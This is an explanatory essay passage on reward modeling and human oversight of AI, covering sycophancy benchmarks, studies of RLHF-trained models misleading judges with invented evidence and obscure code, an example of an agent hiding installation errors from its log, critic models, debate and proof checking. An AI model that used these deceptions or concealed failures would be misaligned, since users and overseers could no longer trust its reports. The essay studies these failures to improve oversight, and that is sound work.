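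Pooling many people's ratings helps. Peng and colleagues got a better reward model when they drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users, presumably because individual quirks averaged out. But their benchmark measured general quality, so we can't conclude much from it about people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

Suppose that 70% of users prefer warm replies and 30% prefer blunt ones. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking will learn a gap in reward of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favor of warmth. Now take a policy that starts out writing both kinds equally often and train it with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting. The exact solution from the discussion of DPO gives

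$$\frac{\pi(\text{warm})}{\pi(\text{blunt})} = e^{0.85/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy writes warm replies 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, so at the lower value the minority almost never gets the kind of reply it prefers. This happens even though the reward model predicts people's choices as well as possible without knowing who is choosing.

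OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its first account of the April update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the company wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised more ways to personalize the model. So far, reward models have had trouble learning individual tastes. Ma and colleagues tested five methods of fitting a reward model to particular users, and these picked the answer that suited the user 49% to 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. (The dataset had only one question per user, which gave the methods little to work with.)

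Personalization can also make sycophancy worse, because an assistant that knows a user's beliefs has more to agree with. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Sycophancy in current models

Leading models still give in to users who are wrong. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of a false belief, never concedes and makes a new argument every turn. They counted a collapse when the model being tested asserted the false belief as its own view. Each figure below covers 100 questions, including the 2 to 8 on which the model did not give the correct position at the start.

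| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result. More troubling, among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, but on the twelfth turn it agreed that they use weight sensors, even though its reasoning had identified the agreement as a lie.

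A single sycophancy score can be misleading. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models for moral verdicts and then pushed back. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback when the user confidently stated the opposite opinion, but 5 points more often when the user only questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

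It is also unclear whether sycophancy is declining. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models reversed their positions less often, with rates ranging from 5.3% of topics for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to discouraging or moralizing replies. But in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

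### Does the quick reversal vindicate the design?

A defender of reward modeling can point out that OpenAI found the fault and reversed it within days, the kind of correction Leike and colleagues wanted continuing feedback to allow. People noticed what the offline tests had missed, and some testers did so before the release. That is good evidence for keeping people involved, and for letting them judge a model's overall behavior as well as rate single answers.

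The GPT-4o episode is weaker evidence for the 2018 loop, in which corrections arrive while the agent is still learning. OpenAI corrected the model after releasing it to everyone, first by giving it new instructions and then by returning to the old version. This worked because an acceptable old version existed. People were also involved at every earlier stage, pressing the buttons that supplied the new reward signal and approving the model in the trial.

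The fault in GPT-4o was also unusually easy to see. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, all of them already released, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. A milder tendency of this kind can be mistaken for politeness, and users who like it have no reason to complain.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should be closer to what people intend than a reaction to one answer. But Han and colleagues caution that long-term outcomes, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to model than heart reactions. Someone may also return to a chatbot every day because it flatters them.

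## Human judges and models trained to win their approval

ChatGPT's users rated answers by how much they liked them. A judge paid to decide whether an answer is correct should be harder to win over, and according to the second assumption, judging an answer is easier than producing one. But training gives the policy thousands of attempts to learn what earns approval, while the judge still has a few minutes per answer.

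### Wrong answers that judges accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Judges then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

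The 35 reading judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The 10 programming judges were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. All of them earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of arguments in this task. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so they based the programming reward on how judges tested programs. Judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two judges' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and the judges' verdicts.

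Judges then evaluated answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

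True correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. They hadn't become careless, since programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often revealed the error by defending one choice and then shifting to the other, or by inventing evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it argued consistently for one side, quoted the passage selectively and invented more convincing evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

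The trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the judge's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than it had under the flawed rewards, so the damage came from those rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged programs, but on Wen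 and colleagues' models the method did little better than chance.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The judges worked under time pressure and gave only a verdict of right or wrong. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more expert judges would have done better.

### What the models and reward models could see

Other researchers found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the work. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the code had cut the stories so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the answers to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the stories. In the rerun, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

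If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognize it, the policy can raise its reward only by sounding better. Chandna and colleagues therefore gave both the full story, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the policy's stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to 50%, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

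Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward model, and they used no human judges. The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

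People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but this criticism changes the explanation. The second assumption was false in the reading task by construction, since the reward model had no way to evaluate the outcome, so the experiment shows what training does when checking is impossible. It is weak evidence that RLHF produces misleading models when the reward model has the information needed to evaluate answers. In the corrected version, learning to answer correctly apparently earned more reward than bluffing.

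Outside the laboratory, however, evaluators often can't see the relevant facts. Someone who asks an agent to compare fifty hotels will probably not open the fifty web pages.

### When hiding an error pays

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from such evaluators. In its main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The user judges the work from a log. The agent can add a few characters to its command to discard any error messages, so that the log shows no sign of a failed installation.

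Suppose the driver is worth 1 to the user, a failed CUDA installation costs 5, and concealing the failure costs a further 1. A visible failure is then worth $1 - 5 = -4$ and a hidden one $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$. But after a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had installed the driver and stopped, which is worth 1. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log conceals a failure, it seems to be worth

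$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the user will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 98.8% of the time. Suppose the agent could also repair the installation, an option that the original example doesn't have, but this takes so long that the user values the final result at only 0.2.

| What the agent does after the failure | True value | Value to a user who sees only the log |
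|---|---|---|
| Leaves the error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Repairs the installation slowly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hides the error | −5 | 0.4 |

A reward model that learns this user's preferences perfectly will score hiding the error highest, although it is the worst of the three. Better reward modeling can't fix this, because the mistake is already in the comparisons. Lang and colleagues point out that replacing the reward model with DPO doesn't avoid the problem, for the same reason.

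Their general result follows from a simple piece of accounting. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy's behavior and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value as it appears to the user. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the user overestimates the behavior and $E^-$ the average amount by which the user underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

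If RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, the difference $E^+ - E^-$ must have grown. Either the user now overestimates more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or the user underestimates less, at a cost in real value. They call the second case *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in great detail and leaves no time to discuss the next steps. (Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

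A more suspicious user is harder to fool, but in the example, hiding the error still earns more approval than showing it until the user is more than 83% sure that a log like this conceals a failure. Suspicion that high causes another problem. Suppose that a successful CUDA installation is worth 10 but has only a 25% chance of succeeding. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, because trying CUDA as well has an expected value of −0.25. But a user who is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4. Training will therefore favor trying the installation and showing the result, even though it will probably fail.

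Lang and colleagues treat the user's suspicion as fixed. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing everything, so telling evaluators what the agent has been doing lately should help. Another option is to build the user's beliefs into the reward model. In four toy cases where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, this method found it in three. But a developer would have to know those beliefs, which vary from person to person, and in some situations several reward functions would still fit the same feedback.

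### Critiques from another model

Leike and colleagues expected from the start that people would need help with judging, and they planned to provide it through recursive reward modeling. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike, tested a simple form of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to write critiques of summaries. In one case, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

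People looked for flaws in summaries, some with the help of eight model-written critiques. Those with the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. To test whether they were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Unassisted judges found the planted flaw 27% of the time and assisted judges 45%. The writers of these summaries considered about the same share of the reported flaws valid in both groups (73% and 71%).

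That is a real improvement, but assisted judges still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy for people, and many of the extra flaws they found were minor.

Saunders and colleagues then asked whether a model can explain everything it notices. They compared three scores:

- *Generation* is the average quality of the model's answers.
- *Discrimination* is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
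- *Critique* is the quality when the model writes two answers and a criticism of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

If these were 5.0, 5.4 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale, the model could recognize better answers than it usually writes, but could explain only half of that advantage to a person.

In the experiments, discrimination and critique generally beat generation, so models could detect and describe flaws they hadn't avoided. This supports the second assumption for the model itself. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and a logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about the same in larger and smaller models.

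That gap matters because a user can't confirm a flaw that nobody has described. Saunders and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation for some of it, which is that the models might recognize a careless labeler's writing style and mark the answer down without having found anything wrong with it.

### Invented bugs

OpenAI moved on to computer code with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) present the work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* as a response to a basic limit of RLHF: people can't always evaluate a model's output correctly.

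In OpenAI's example, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's location begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer could easily miss this flaw, but anyone who has read the criticism can test it with a folder called "/safedir2".

Trainers who used CriticGPT caught many more problems and wrote more thorough critiques than they did alone. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but the critiques people wrote with it included fewer of these than the critiques CriticGPT produced alone.

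An invented bug does less harm when the judge can easily check whether it is real. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and that a critic finds 16 of those bugs but also invents one in 24 of the 80 sound programs. A judge who believes every report rejects 40 programs, most of them sound. With the same critic, a judge who tests each report rejects only the 16 faulty programs, and the testing takes 40 minutes if each report takes a minute. If each report took a day to check, the judge might do better without the critic.

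### Debates before human judges

A critic that always looks for faults gives the judge only one side of the argument. In a debate, a second AI system defends the answer, and the judge can see which objections the defender fails to answer. Researchers have compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge asks questions. Consultancy is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the policy argues for its own answer.

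*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with people. Its 507 judges assessed claims about obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. The judges chose between the two claims before and after the debate or consultation.

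| Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate were statistically significant, and the change under consultancy was not. But the improvement for single judges is less impressive than it looks, because they started nearly nine points below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only about eight points above it. The votes are better evidence because they ended further above 50%. Letting the judges discuss the question with one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

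Confident judges were also right more often. Among those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts as training data. However, nobody had trained the debaters against these judges. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, judges became more likely to call a wrong answer right with 100% confidence after the model was trained to win their approval, so this filter might fail on models trained that way.

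Earlier experiments had mixed results. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates about reading passages did not help judges in 2022, but later debates did when the debaters could read a passage the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Judges' prior beliefs also matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7% among skeptical ones, who had more to correct.

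Debate did not reliably help AI judges, which developers would much rather use because they are cheap. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Help that a judge can check

The assistance that worked best gave judges something small to verify. A computer science student can spend ten minutes assessing a claim that a long program is correct and still be fooled, but needs only seconds to check a claim that the program crashes when the input is 0. The same kind of help could expose the tactics that Wen and colleagues found. A helper could search the passage for a quotation and report that it isn't there, or supply a test case beyond the two or three simple ones that judges tend to write. A consultant doesn't give the judge a small claim to check,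 so the judge has to assess the whole argument without hearing from anyone who has a reason to attack it.

Critics can't help when neither they nor the judge can see the evidence. If the agent has discarded the error message, a critic that reads the same log as the judge will find nothing wrong. The remedy is to keep a record that the agent can't alter and give the critic access to it. Critiques also help little when checking a criticism is as hard as judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change, where evaluating the plan raises difficult economic questions that may require climate predictions to answer.

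The helper also has to improve as the policy does. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to describe, but that their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. Oversight is less likely to succeed when the critic is a separate, weaker system than the one it oversees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. The judge's advantage will therefore probably shrink if a developer upgrades the policy but not the critic.

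None of the experiments with assisted people described above trained a policy to win those people's approval, but the second assumption must hold under that kind of training. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies with AI judges, cited by Carro and colleagues. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

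## Automated checking of mathematical proofs and software

Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This assumption should be most likely to hold for mathematical proofs and software. A program that checks proofs doesn't run out of time or accept a bad argument, as a human judge can, and software tests share some of this advantage.

### How Lean checks a proof

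Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity.

A textbook proof may skip a step by calling it obvious, but in Lean the author states the theorem and supplies every step, often by running routines that fill in the small ones. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from what came before by fixed logical rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as $2k$ and $2m$ and shows that $2k + 2m = 2(k+m)$. The kernel would reject the step if the right-hand side were $2km$. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so people can rely on a proof from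 an AI system they don't trust.

Until recently, writing such proofs was very slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. AI systems now write most of the Lean code, including code that checks their own discoveries.

### Finding and checking the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, while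 its total energy stays finite.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text, which would take one person more than 700 years to read without a break. OpenAI's staff helped by assigning different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passing useful ideas between them. The approach also drew heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

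Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Finding the proof had taken about five times as long. The difference in computation may be larger or smaller, because OpenAI doesn't say how many agents or tokens the second stage used. Most of the 17 hours presumably went into writing the Lean code, which nobody has to do again. The code is public in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which lists two commands for downloading the necessary files and rerunning the check.

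Cook tried to estimate what the translation would have cost in human labor. The paper has 166 pages. If a page of research is 20 times as hard to formalize as a page of a textbook, the job would take

$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800$$

hours of work. The factor of 20 is a guess, and hours of human work are not the same as hours on a computer, but the estimate explains why nobody used to check research papers this way as a matter of course. The second assumption holds very well here. Checking took a fraction of the time, and the verdict is far more reliable than any human judge's in the experiments on reading passages and programs.

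### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, a step that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls crucial. Lean's definitions can surprise a newcomer. For example, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if the author declared both as natural numbers. A statement about every object of some kind is also automatically true if no such objects exist. Lean would therefore accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a multiple of 7, because there are no such primes.

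If the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem left out the word "smooth", Lean could accept a proof of a much weaker theorem. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved that speeds can become infinite in the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the outside force they used was not smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI's formal theorem is short enough to compare with the official problem. It states that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting state and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

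Lean users make this comparison easier by writing *challenge files*, which contain the definitions and the theorem but leave the proof blank. A participant in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025) recommends these files because they give everyone the same statement to prove, but warns that the statement itself may be wrong. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

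*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) examines one of these files closely. The theorem concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers. The school method takes about $n^3$ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and many researchers expected it to fall eventually to 2, since the answer has $n^2$ entries. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The challenge file allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, counts each as one operation, requires every entry to be exactly right, and states that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4.

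The file also shows that the formal theorem omits two parts of OpenAI's paper. The paper allows division, and it proves that for every $n$ from 2 upward the job needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. Omitting division matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent for the usual kinds of numbers. A reader can find these differences in the short file without reading the proof's 257,771 lines of Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that line count from a rebuild of the proof, which passed two independent checking programs.

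People also have to decide which results matter. To reach the exponent, OpenAI's model first proved a result about checking whether all the entries in a list are different. This result implies that a circuit of simple yes-or-no operations that solves this problem must grow faster than in proportion to the length of the list. Researchers had tried to prove a bound of this kind since the 1970s, but OpenAI didn't point out that its result implied one. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on a story in *New Scientist*, reports that two outsiders, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed the bound after publication, and that Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated".

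OpenAI's Lean code covered a more general kind of network, and the step from those networks to ordinary circuits was written only in prose. *Go Check Yourself* wrote that step in Lean and also proved that circuits which solve the problem exist under its definition. Without the second proof, the bound might have been true only because there were no such circuits, as with the claim about even primes.

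People may still learn very little from a verified proof. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that a Navier–Stokes solution would hardly change weather modeling. He also worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read".

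In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof had a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof, this time with no outside force, had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only as an enormous Lean file, from which mathematicians were trying to extract the main ideas. They do this work for important results even when nobody doubts the proofs. Weeks after OpenAI released its October proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, Shpilka (2026) rewrote it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

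In reward modeling, the proof checker Lean can supply an almost perfect reward for validity, but it can't check whether a proof is clear or interesting. An agent trained only on Lean's output therefore has no incentive to write proofs that people can follow. If the user wants to understand the result, a person still has to judge the proof's clarity, with the usual difficulties of human evaluation.

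### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, where errors are easier to miss. Maier reports that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that it had not formalized, after someone found a sign error.

Even experienced graders disagree about such proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues had people mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Human graders were right about 90% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested as a grader, was right about 85% of the time. Models had quickly become better graders. A few months earlier, in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had found that two leading models gave solutions to olympiad problems up to 20 times as many points as human experts did.

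DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't check them reliably. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) describes how the company later trained a language model to check them. This verifier reads a proof, describes any problems it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek first trained the verifier to match scores from human experts.

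A verifier trained only to match the scores can correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the score with a flaw that isn't there. (Lai and colleagues found the same fault in judges of ordinary conversation.) DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward. The second grader's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

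The verifier then served as the reward model for an agent that writes proofs. The agent also graded its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for claiming that a faulty proof was complete. As the agent improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof, kept the objections that further checks confirmed, and used the results to train the verifier further. Using a large amount of computation per problem, the final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

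This system is close to the 2018 design because its learned reward model keeps training alongside the agent, and it worked on a task where R1's fixed rules could not. But competition proofs are short, and experts broadly agree about what makes one complete, so we can't infer from the system's success whether a similar verifier could be trusted with a 166-page paper full of new methods.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

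Programmers check software mainly by running tests. A test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one, which usually takes seconds. Unlike a Lean proof, a set of passed tests does not guarantee that the program works on untested inputs. A function meant to sort any list might pass tests on lists of three and five items and still crash on an empty one.

Until early 2026, many developers measured AI coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. The model receives a user's bug report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the bug and whether everything else still works.

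OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem, but abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts.

| Fault in the problem | Share of the 138 |
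|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't require | 35.5% |
| Tests cover features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The audit didn't examine 362 of the 500.

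In one faulty problem, the user wanted a diagram tool to show the types of variables. The tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a patch that did everything the user asked would fail if it used another name. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

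Faulty tests can also make a model look better than it is. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem's description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the project's published release notes and passed. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of its tests are so lenient that they let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers who reviewed the tasks chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while an automated review by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. The agents helped find suspicious tasks but missed many of the lenient tests that the engineers caught.

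When a developer uses tests as a reward, both kinds of error can harm training. If a test rejects good patches, training wastes correct attempts and may teach the agent to guess what the test's author had in mind. If it accepts incomplete patches, training teaches the agent to stop early, and the agent's score will keep rising.

### Patches that pass tests but don't get merged

A patch has to satisfy the project's *maintainers*, the programmers who look after the code and decide which changes to merge. They care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change later. Ordinary tests don't measure any of these qualities.

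METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has studied whether AI-written code that passes tests is also ready to merge. In a small study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. In a larger study from March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench tests.

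Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written patches and used the acceptance rate for these as a baseline. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 AI patches pass the tests, that maintainers would merge 20 of the 100, and that they accept 80% of the human patches. The adjusted merge rate is then 20% divided by 0.8, or 25%, which is half the test score. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, reports that the merge rate and the automated score differ by 24 percentage points on average. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. Others broke unrelated code or failed to do their main job, which the tests should have caught.

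The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they could do. The result does show that the tests measured only part of what maintainers wanted.

The company Cognition tried to measure more of it with a benchmark described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, published in June 2026. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric by the maintainers, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, cleanliness and the project's conventions.

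Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%. Leading models had already reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by February. FrontierCode's tasks are different and harder, so stricter grading explains only some of the gap.

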